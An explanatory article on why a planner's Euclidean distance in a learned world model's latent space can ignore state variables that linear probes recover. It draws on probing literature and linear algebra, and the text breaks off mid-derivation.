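# Decodable versus usable: why a planner's distance can ignore a variable that a probe recovers

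## How a planner chooses actions inside a learned model

In TwoRoom, a small simulated navigation task, a linear regression on the vectors inside a learned model of the environment accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the agent's position. But a planner that chose the agent's actions by comparing those same vectors reached only about 7% of distant goals (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*).

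The learned model is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Control engineers planned with predictive models in the 1960s and 1970s (Maes, Le Lidec et al., *stable-worldmodel*, 2026), but they mostly wrote the equations themselves or built simulators by hand. Newer systems learn the model from recorded video and actions. An *encoder* turns each image into a vector, called the *latent*, and a *predictor* takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent.

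The *planner*, which is separate from both parts, chooses the actions. It is a search procedure, usually with no learned weights of its own, that tries out action sequences inside the model and returns the best one it finds. The regression in the opening example is a *probe*, a small model that researchers fit afterwards to see whether they can recover some known quantity from the latents, and the planner never uses it.

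### One planning cycle

The task arrives as a pair of pictures, one of the scene as it is and one of the scene as it should be. There is no reward and no written instruction. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, set out the cycle that later systems largely kept:

1. The encoder $f$ turns the current image $o_0$ into a latent $z_0 = f(o_0)$ and the goal image $o_g$ into a latent $z_g = f(o_g)$.
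2. The planner draws a few hundred action sequences at random. Each one is a *candidate*.
3. For each candidate $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$, the predictor $p$ starts from $\hat z_0 = z_0$ and computes $\hat z_{t+1} = p(\hat z_t, a_t)$, feeding each output back in as the next input, until it reaches a final latent $\hat z_H$. The simulator plays no part in this; the whole rollout happens in latent space.
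4. The planner gives each candidate a cost, the squared distance from its final latent to the goal latent.
5. It keeps the cheapest candidates, shifts its sampling towards them, and goes back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds the agent carries out some or all of the resulting plan. The cycle then starts again from a fresh image.

The cost in step 4 is

$$C(a_{0:H-1}) \;=\; \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2 \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\hat z_{H,j} - z_{g,j}\right)^2,$$

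where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a latent. It is zero only when the predicted final latent coincides with the goal latent. Two features of the formula matter later. Every coordinate enters with the same weight, whatever it happens to encode. And only the last latent counts, so a candidate earns nothing for the route it took.

Steps 2 to 5 make up the *cross-entropy method*, a general-purpose optimiser that needs no gradients. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, at first with mean zero and unit variance. In each round it samples $N$ candidates, ranks them by cost, and calls the $K$ cheapest the *elites*. The mean and variance of the elites become the mean and variance of the next round's Gaussian:

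$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} a^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \operatorname{Var}_{i \in \text{elites}}\!\left(a^{(i)}\right).$$

Suppose that most of the thirty lowest-cost candidates, the elites, begin by moving right. The next batch will then tend to begin the same way and vary less, and after several rounds the samples cluster together. The planner uses the final mean as its plan. All elites count equally in the average, so the cost affects the update only by determining which candidates are elites. The planner therefore needs the cost only to rank candidates well. Taking the square root of every cost would leave the plan unchanged because the ranking would stay the same.

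The cross-entropy method can settle on a mediocre plan and struggles when there are many action dimensions, but it still seems to be a better choice for these models than gradient descent, which adjusts the actions by differentiating the planning objective through the predictor. Zhou and colleagues tested both on a block-pushing task without replanning. The cross-entropy method succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 28% for gradient descent.

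Finally, the planner replans as it acts. Each predictor step takes the previous step's output as input, so errors build up along a rollout, and starting again from a new image removes them. Engineers call short plans with repeated replanning *model predictive control*. In Zhou and colleagues' version of the two-room task, it raised success from 74% to 96%.

In Li and colleagues' TwoRoom experiments, an action is a pair of velocities. The predictor advances in blocks of five actions, and each candidate sequence spans five blocks, so it contains 25 actions, or 50 numbers. The planner samples 300 candidates, keeps 30, and repeats this ten times, scoring 3,000 sequences for a single plan. The agent then executes all 25 actions before it receives the next image. With the usual limit of 50 actions per attempt, the planner runs twice.

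This arithmetic makes near and far goals different problems. If the goal is within 25 actions, some candidate can reach it, and the cost only has to detect that it has arrived. No candidate in the first round of planning can reach a goal farther away, so the cost has to identify which one has made the most progress, which is much harder to do with a distance between vectors.

### LeWorldModel

The main test subject in this line of work is LeWorldModel, or LeWM (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *LeWorldModel*), which was designed to be small and simple to train. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder, a compact vision transformer, turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a latent of 192 numbers. Its predictor is a second transformer, roughly twice as large. Both train together on recorded episodes of images and actions, without rewards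 or position labels.

The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The encoder processes frame $t$, the predictor forecasts the next latent from it and the action, and the loss compares the forecast with the encoding of the next frame. If this were the only term, the encoder could map every image to the same vector and the predictor could always output that vector, giving zero error but a useless model. Researchers call this *collapse*. Singh (2026) points out in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* that LeWM's gradient flows into both sides of the comparison. This exposes LeWM to collapse because training can lower the error by moving the target as well as by improving the forecast.

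SIGReg, the second term, is there to rule collapse out. The name stands for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer, and Balestriero and LeCun proposed it in 2025. It penalises a batch of latents $Z$ to the extent that their distribution departs from a standard Gaussian, which has mean zero, variance one in every direction, and no correlation between directions. Comparing distributions in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg works with one-dimensional shadows. It draws 1,024 random unit directions $u$, projects every latent onto each, and tests whether the resulting numbers $h_n = u \cdot z_n$ look like draws from a bell curve. The test is the Epps–Pulley statistic,

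$$T(h) \;=\; \int w(t)\, \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} \;-\; e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 dt,$$

where $w$ is a weighting function. The first term inside the bars is the empirical characteristic function of the projected latents, a summary that pins down their distribution, and the second is the same function for a standard normal. SIGReg is the average of $T$ over all the directions. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies the shortcut: if every one-dimensional projection of a distribution is standard normal, the whole distribution is a standard Gaussian.

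This penalises collapse. If all latents are identical, all the $h_n$ are equal, so the first term has absolute value one for every $t$, while the second falls quickly towards zero as $t$ grows. The gap is large in every direction, and only spreading the latents out closes it. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the LeWM paper (0.09 in the released configuration, Singh notes), and it is the only setting in the loss that needs much tuning.

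Neither term in the training loss refers to a goal or a task. The prediction term favours latents that are easy to forecast. SIGReg fixes the overall shape of the latent distribution but not which states lie where within it, since a standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. Squared distance appears in the loss only between a forecast and the latent of the frame it was meant to match. Nothing in training requires the distance between two latents to grow with the number of steps between them.

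### DINO-WM and PLDM

Two other systems serve as comparisons, and they differ from LeWM mainly in how they avoid collapse. DINO-WM avoids it by not training its encoder. Zhou and colleagues froze the weights of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model pretrained on a very large image collection, and trained only a predictor on top. DINOv2 produces 384 numbers for each of 14 × 14 image patches, so a DINO-WM latent holds about 75,000 numbers, while LeWM's holds 192. The larger latent slows planning, and Maes and colleagues found that LeWM plans up to 48 times faster.

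PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), by Sobal and colleagues, is closer to LeWM. It also trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels, but it uses several penalties to prevent collapse. One keeps the spread of each latent coordinate from shrinking, another discourages correlation between coordinates, a third keeps consecutive latents close, and a fourth requires that a small network can infer the action from the latents before and after it. According to the LeWM paper, PLDM's training loss has seven terms in all, with six weights to set.

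The three are nearly interchangeable for planning. Each scores a candidate by some norm of the difference between the predicted final latent and the goal latent (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*). V-JEPA 2, a larger video-based model, does the same but sums absolute differences instead of squared ones.

### The tasks

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses all five of the simulated tasks that recur in this literature.

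| Task | What the agent has to do | Variables that matter |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Move a dot to a target, through a door if the target is in the other room | The dot's horizontal and vertical position |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a target pose | Position and angle of the block, position of the pusher |
| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a target pose | The joint angles |
| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and put it down at a target | Position of the cube, position of the gripper |
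| PointMaze | Drive a ball that has inertia through a maze | Position of the ball, and its velocity along the way |

In PushT and Cube, the agent can change the object's pose only through contact, and Hu and colleagues stress that success depends on the object's final position and orientation. A cost that barely changes with the object's pose gives the planner little guidance, even if it tracks the robot arm closely.

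TwoRoom is the simplest of the five. The picture depends only on the dot's position, so two numbers describe the state completely. A wall with a single door divides the arena. Two points on opposite sides of the wall can be a few pixels apart and still be dozens of steps from each other, because the dot has to go through the door. Distance in space therefore differs from *reachability*, the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. A good planner must sometimes move the dot farther from the goal in space to reach the door.

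Success rates on TwoRoom depend on how far away the goal is. Evaluators usually take the start and goal from the same recorded episode, which guarantees that a route exists, and the gap between the two frames sets the difficulty. Singh ran one set of released LeWM weights under both of the protocols described in the paper and its code. The planner reached 84% of goals 25 steps ahead when allowed 50 actions, but 14% of goals 100 steps ahead when allowed 150. The failure in the opening paragraph concerns far goals. Research groups also use different versions of the environment. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) counts 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 updates between the PLDM and DINO-WM versions of the two-room code, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

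### The cost as the only measure of progress

On the *stable-worldmodel* platform, which Maes et al. built so that groups could share environments and planners, the only thing a planner needs from a world model is a function that returns a cost for each candidate action sequence. Replacing the cross-entropy method with another search procedure changes how the planner searches for low-cost sequences, but not how each sequence's cost is computed. You et al. call the distance to the goal latent the "sole signal" that guides the search.

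Suppose the dot in TwoRoom is in the left-hand room and its goal is just across the wall. One candidate ends in the doorway, and another ends against the wall, directly opposite the goal. The first is better because the dot has to go through the doorway, but the planner ranks candidates only by the sum of squared differences between their final latents and the goal latent. If the second candidate has the lower sum, it ranks higher, and if enough of the elites resemble it, the next round of samples will cluster against the wall too. This can happen even when the predictor forecasts both endings correctly and both latents record the dot's position to within a pixel or two. That accuracy helps only if it changes the sums in the right direction and by enough to change the order. When the ordering is bad, a longer search mostly finds the wrong candidates more reliably.

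In the paper that introduced LeWM, the model performed worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM on TwoRoom, the easiest of its tasks, although a linear probe recovered position from its latents as well as from PLDM's. Maes and colleagues concluded that missing information was not the cause and suggested the dynamics model or the planning procedure instead, without determining which. They also suggested that SIGReg may suit such a simple environment badly, because it pushes the latents to fill 192 dimensions when the scene varies in only two. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) attributes the problem to the planner's cost function. It argues that latent distance does not measure progress on the task, that the regularizer adds noise to the latents, and that the latents carry detail irrelevant to the goal. Its method therefore changes only the distance formula and leaves the encoder and predictor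 frozen.

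## What a probe shows and what it leaves open

Maes and colleagues found that a probe could recover the dot's position from LeWM's latents in TwoRoom, so they ruled out missing information as the cause of the model's trouble there. They also treat probe scores as a first measure of how much physics the model understands. Since at least 2019, language-model researchers have debated what such scores show, and most of their objections also apply to planning.

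### Fitting and scoring a probe

Fitting starts from a trained encoder whose weights no longer change. The researcher runs recorded frames through it and stores each latent $z_i$ next to a quantity $y_i$ that the simulator knows exactly, such as the dot's two coordinates. A linear probe predicts $\hat y = Wz + b$. For a LeWM latent of 192 numbers and a two-dimensional position, $W$ and $b$ hold 386 numbers between them. Ridge regression, a common way to choose them, minimises

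$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W z_i - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error on the training frames, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, two latent coordinates that nearly duplicate each other can get huge weights of opposite sign that fit the training frames but predict poorly on new ones. Once the means are subtracted from the latents and targets, the solution is $W = Y^\top Z (Z^\top Z + \alpha I)^{-1}$, where the rows of $Z$ and $Y$ are the latents and their targets. It doesn't depend on a random starting point, so the same data and $\alpha$ give the same probe.

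The usual score is the coefficient of determination on frames that played no part in the fit:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y \rVert^2}.$$

A probe that always guesses the mean $\bar y$ has an $R^2$ of 0, a perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean has a negative $R^2$. Li and colleagues report 99.8% of the variance explained for TwoRoom, which is an $R^2$ of 0.998. The remaining 0.2% corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5% of position's standard deviation, since the square root of 0.002 is about 0.045.

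The held-out frames should come from episodes not used for training. Maes and colleagues' TwoRoom data contain 10,000 episodes of about 92 steps each, and neighbouring frames in an episode look almost the same. If the researcher shuffles frames from all episodes before splitting them, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, and the score partly measures how well the probe interpolates along routes in that set. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, split their data by whole trajectories, nine to one. The leak probably matters little for 386 weights fitted to hundreds of thousands of frames, but it matters more for a flexible probe and a small dataset.

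Many studies add a shallow nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers. It can recover a variable that the latent encodes nonlinearly, and angles are a typical example. When a block turns through a full circle, its image returns to what it was at the start, but the recorded angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0. A linear function of a smoothly changing latent can't make that jump, but an MLP can at least approximate it. A low linear score with a high MLP score therefore suggests that the latent contains the information but doesn't encode it linearly.

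### Probe scores for LeWorldModel and Sub-JEPA

Maes and colleagues probed LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM on PushT for the position of the pusher and the position and angle of the block. In *Sub-JEPA*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol for a variant of LeWM that applies the Gaussian penalty in many small random subspaces instead of across the whole latent. Both papers report the mean squared error and the Pearson correlation $r$ between predicted and true values. The table shows $r$ in brackets.

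| Variable | Probe | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM | Sub-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | Linear | 1.888 (0.977) | 0.090 (0.955) | 0.052 (0.974) | 0.048 (0.976) |
| Pusher position | MLP | 0.003 (0.999) | 0.014 (0.993) | 0.004 (0.998) | 0.002 (0.999) |
| Block position | Linear | 0.006 (0.997) | 0.122 (0.938) | 0.029 (0.986) | 0.024 (0.988) |
| Block position | MLP | 0.002 (0.999) | 0.011 (0.994) | 0.001 (0.999) | 0.001 (1.000) |
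| Block angle | Linear | 0.050 (0.979) | 0.446 (0.745) | 0.187 (0.902) | 0.218 (0.884) |
| Block angle | MLP | 0.009 (0.995) | 0.056 (0.972) | 0.021 (0.990) | 0.021 (0.990) |

LeWM beats PLDM on every row, and an MLP recovers every variable almost perfectly from LeWM's latents. The first cell for DINO-WM looks odd because it combines a high correlation with an error of 1.888. Most of the other errors in the table are very close to $1 - r^2$, as they would be if the targets had a variance of one. On that scale, an error of 1.888 is worse than guessing the mean every time. A probe can fail like this despite a high correlation because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. For example, predictions that are all twice as large as the true values still correlate perfectly with them.

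Zhao and colleagues found that a linear probe recovers the block's angle slightly less well from Sub-JEPA than from LeWM, and they suspect that the subspaces break up the circular structure of rotation. The gap closes with an MLP probe. Yet Sub-JEPA planned better on PushT, where success depends on that angle, with a success rate of 89.0% against LeWM's 84.7%. Both rates vary by five or six points between random seeds, so this is weak evidence that the model with the worse linear score plans better, but it doesn't support the idea that a better linear score for a task variable brings better planning.

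TwoRoom gives a stronger hint. The linear probe reached a correlation of only 0.824 on DINO-WM, compared with 0.996 on both LeWM and PLDM. Yet in the success rates that Wang and colleagues collect from earlier work, DINO-WM reaches 100% of the nearby TwoRoom goals, PLDM 97% and LeWM 87%. The systems differ in other ways, including the size of their latents, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but it does show that a system with a lower probe score can plan more successfully.

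In the Cube task, Maes and colleagues' linear probe recovered the gripper's position from LeWM's latents with a correlation of 0.991, but its yaw, the direction it faces, with only 0.124. The MLP reached 0.213 for yaw. Such a failure may be more useful for planning than a success. A successful probe doesn't show that a distance between latents responds to the variable, but if even a flexible probe can't recover the yaw, that distance is unlikely to respond to it reliably.

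### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so a good score could reflect what the probe learned more than any order in the latents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word in a sentence. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag.

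*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it was barely better on the real tags but much better at learning random ones. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

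Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict tags by recognizing words rather than by reading an encoding of the tags.

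Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is a strange standard for judging probes. Real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control word always has the same tag, so the best way to solve the task is with a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from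 the probe alone.

Control tasks are still used despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to concerns about probe capacity. More recent work has adapted the control to the shortcuts a probe could find in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states from a reasoning chain into another run of the model and trains probes to distinguish the states that succeed there from those that fail. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes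 beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

For world models, memorising is a minor concern with a linear probe of 386 weights, but shortcuts are a larger one. In PushT the pusher has to touch the block to move it, so the two are often close together in the recorded episodes, and a probe could probably predict the block's position partly from the pusher's. A control that shuffles block positions among frames with similar pusher positions would show how much of the score remains.

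### How much information, and how easy to extract

Accuracy also depends on the size of the probe and the number of training examples. Large probes with plenty of data can reach similar scores on very different representations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of effort, the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the latents. This number is small if a simple rule links latents to labels, and large if the link is complicated, because more bits go to describing the rule or correcting its mistakes.

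In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on what Bob has received, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, after which they train again on the larger set. For $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid z_j)},$$

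where $z_j$ is the latent that goes with label $y_j$, and $q_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_{s-1}$ examples. A probe that does well after a few examples makes all the later blocks cheap.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a two-layer MLP was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes noise better than grammar. Description length, measured with the online code, gave the correct order, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while description length was right in all ten. A second version of the method, which prunes the probe as it trains, kept 33 and 49 hidden units in its two layers for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

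Voita and Titov also probed a version of ELMo with random weights above its word embeddings. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, although the code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. A network can evidently pass along a lot of decodable information without having learned anything. An untrained encoder is therefore a useful baseline for world models too, where the variable of interest is often plainly visible in the image.

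Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view of probe size. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H_q$ is the probe's average log loss. A better probe tightens the bound, so researchers should use the best one they can build, however complex. On this view there is no difference between a representation that encodes the property and a probe that has learned the task.

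The same argument undermines probing altogether. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and an encoder that never maps two different inputs to the same vector doesn't lose any, so its output contains exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this result. Their experiments also suggest that representations differ little on the usual tests. The language model BERT gave higher estimates for part of speech than plain word vectors in only five of eleven languages. They conclude that the field should work out what *ease of extraction* means, because the amount of information can't be used to distinguish representations.

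TwoRoom fits this argument well because the image fully determines the dot's position, so no encoder could add information about it. An MLP probe recovers the position from LeWM's latents with a correlation of 1.000, which shows that the encoder kept it. Only the linear probe shows anything about how the latents arrange that information.

### Properties that the training task never needed

A model may not use a property even when a probe can easily extract it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set of 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the judgement. They trained one model on this set and another on an equally large set with mixed tenses, froze both, and probed them for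 tense.

The probes did about equally well. For one architecture, a recurrent network that averages over words, accuracy was 82.79% when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% when it had varied, with chance at 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, which are nearly equal and still above chance.

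The past-tense filter relied on a parser whose labels matched the standard ones only about 89% of the time, so some other tenses may have been included. A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. The models compared strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller encoders kept less of this information, which suggests that encoders keep it partly because the representation has spare room.

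DINO-WM is a similar case. Its encoder, DINOv2, was never trained on PushT, yet a linear probe recovers the block's position from it better than from any other model in the table. The score reflects what DINOv2 learned from general image training and doesn't show whether the planner uses that information.

LeWM's case is slightly different. Its training favors an encoder that retains position, because the next frame is hard to predict without it. The doubt is about the planner, which is used after training and applies a distance formula that was not fitted to the task.

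Defenders of probing can accept most of this. Ravichander and colleagues object only to using probes to find out which information a model relies on. Researchers with that question have turned to interventions, such as erasing a direction and checking whether the output changes. Ravichander and colleagues still recommend probes for checking what is available to a later system built on the representation, and they note that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. Pimentel and colleagues grant simple probes one advantage, that they may reveal whether information has a structure that later systems can easily exploit. But this defence of simple probes assumes that the later system resembles the probe, or can at least learn to do what the probe does.

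### Usable by which reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make that assumption explicit. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains everything about the sender's plans, in the sense of mutual information, and is useless to anyone who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction rules that a given reader is able to use:

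$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The first quantity is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The second, called *V-information*, is the reduction in loss compared with the family's best prediction without $X$. The family must allow predictions that ignore $X$, so V-information is never negative.

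If the family contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, the quantity Pimentel and colleagues use. If it contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, V-information equals $R^2$ times the total variance of $Y$. The two sides of the argument over probe size were measuring the same kind of quantity for different families of rules. Computation can also increase V-information, as decrypting the message does, so an encoder can make raw pixels more usable in a precise sense without adding information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the framework to compare representations by what later models can extract from them.

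A planner's distance is also a reader, and a very limited one. Suppose the quantity of interest is the squared distance in the arena between a candidate's endpoint and the goal. A linear probe with weights $W$ estimates it as

$$\lVert W(z - z_g) \rVert^2 = (z - z_g)^\top W^\top W\,(z - z_g),$$

because the offset $b$ cancels. The planning cost is $(z - z_g)^\top I\,(z - z_g)$, with the identity matrix in the middle. Both have the form $(z - z_g)^\top M\,(z - z_g)$. For 192-dimensional latents a symmetric $M$ has 18,528 free entries. The probe has 384 weights with which to build its $M$, and fitting adjusts all of them to the true positions. It can ignore a direction that has nothing to do with position and amplify one that does. The planner's $M$ is the identity whatever the labels are.

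Even if we fit a scale and an offset to the planner's distance, which doesn't change the ranking as long as the scale is positive, only two numbers are adjustable. Xu and colleagues prove that shrinking a family can never lower its best achievable loss, so plain distance can't predict progress better than the best choice of $M$. It may do nearly as well or far worse, and a probe's $R^2$ doesn't show which, because even exact linear recovery doesn't determine the distance.

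"Usable" means something weaker in the theory of V-information than it does for a planner. V-information is measured with the best rule in a family, and finding that rule requires labels. The planner has no labels and cannot choose its rule. It must also rank a few hundred candidates correctly for one goal, whereas V-information is an average over a whole dataset.

Wang and colleagues compared probe accuracy with planning success in four versions of LeWM, each trained on PushT for one epoch with different additions to the training loss. All four used the same planner and Euclidean cost. Across the versions, linear probes for the state and for two kinds of action differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, while planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Each version had only one training run, so some of that range could be luck. Longer training also shrinks it. After ten epochs, the best version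 reached 98.7%, compared with 96% for the published LeWM.

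## Why exact recovery does not fix the distance

If we stretch or squash a latent, a linear probe can compensate by changing its weights, but a fixed distance has no adjustable weights. Two models can therefore have identical probe scores and still rank plans differently. Linear algebra shows which changes a probe can undo and which of those leave the distance unchanged.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

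Replace every latent $z$ with $z' = Az + t$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed shift. For a probe with weights $W$ and offset $b$, set

$$W' = WA^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - WA^{-1}t.$$

Then $W'z' + b' = Wz + b$. The new probe makes the same prediction as the old one on every frame, so its $R^2$ is the same too. The offset absorbs the shift, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes, and the weights absorb $A$. The squared distance between two latents, meanwhile, becomes

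$$\lVert z'_1 - z'_2 \rVert^2 = (z_1 - z_2)^\top A^\top A\,(z_1 - z_2).$$

The shift cancels when one representation is subtracted from another, but the distance still depends on $A$. Distances keep their order if $A^\top A = cI$ for some positive number $c$, which means that $A$ is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other invertible matrix preserves every ranking. To preserve every ranking, $A$ must keep differences of equal length equal, so it must stretch all directions by the same factor.

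A planner's decision can reverse even in a two-dimensional latent space. Suppose a robot has to bring an object to a mark. One latent coordinate holds the object's distance from the mark, and the other holds the arm's position, which doesn't matter for the task. The goal latent is (0, 0).

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent (object, arm) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Squared distance to the goal | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
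| Latent with the object coordinate halved | (0.5, 2) | (1.5, 0) |
| Squared distance to the goal | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 | 2.25 + 0 = 2.25 |

Plan 1 leaves the object closer to the mark and has the lower cost in the original latent. If we halve the object coordinate, plan 2 has the lower cost. Multiplying the coordinate by any positive factor below about 0.71 also reverses the order. After the halving, a probe still recovers the object's position without error, because it only has to double that coordinate.

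The same holds when the coordinate is noisy. Shrinking the coordinate shrinks its signal and noise by the same factor, so $R^2$ stays the same because it depends only on their ratio. But the coordinate contributes less to the distance, which depends on their absolute size.

This invariance holds exactly only for a probe without a penalty on its weights. Ridge regression penalises the larger weights that a squashed coordinate needs, but the effect is usually tiny. Suppose $N$ frames store a position of unit variance in one coordinate at scale $a$, and no other coordinate is correlated with it. Ridge with penalty $\alpha$ then multiplies the predictions by $Na^2/(Na^2 + \alpha)$. With 100,000 frames, a scale of 0.1 and $\alpha = 1$, this factor is 0.999 and $R^2$ is still above 0.99999, even though the coordinate contributes 100 times less to the squared distance than it would at a scale of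 1.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) demonstrates the effect on a small trained digit classifier. It applies an invertible matrix to the hidden layer and multiplies the final layer's weights by the inverse. The predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarities between hidden vectors change substantially.

Such changes can leave planning unaffected if the cost is learned. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) considers models that score candidates with trained reward and value networks. If those networks and the predictor absorb $A$, every action sequence keeps its score and the cross-entropy method picks the same actions. The planning costs in DINO-WM and LeWM include no such networks.

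### How much each direction contributes

In a real latent the object's position rarely has a coordinate to itself. Hu and colleagues therefore work with principal directions, the perpendicular directions $u_j$ along which the latents vary without correlation. Write $c_j = u_j \cdot (z - \mu)$ for a latent's coordinate along direction $j$, where $\mu$ is the mean latent, and $\lambda_j$ for the variance of $c_j$. The squared distance between two latents is the sum of $(c_j - c'_j)^2$ over all directions. If the two latents are independent draws, the expected size of one term is

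$$\mathbb E\big[(c_j - c'_j)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(c_j) + \operatorname{Var}(c'_j) = 2\lambda_j,$$

because the two coordinates are independent and have the same mean. Hu and colleagues call this quantity *metric leverage*. A direction's share of the average squared distance is its variance divided by the total variance.

SIGReg pushes the variance in every direction towards one. If it succeeded completely in LeWM's 192 dimensions, each direction would contribute 2 to an average squared distance of 384. A two-dimensional state that occupied two of those directions would contribute 4, or about 1.04%. A probe can recover such a state as easily as one that makes up half the distance.

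To show how far the two can come apart, Hu and colleagues construct a latent with $d_z$ independent Gaussian coordinates. The last $d_q$ of them hold the state $q$, multiplied by a scale $a$. The others have unit variance and nothing to do with the state. Dividing the last $d_q$ coordinates by $a$ recovers the state exactly, so a linear probe is perfect at any scale above zero. The squared distance splits into two parts,

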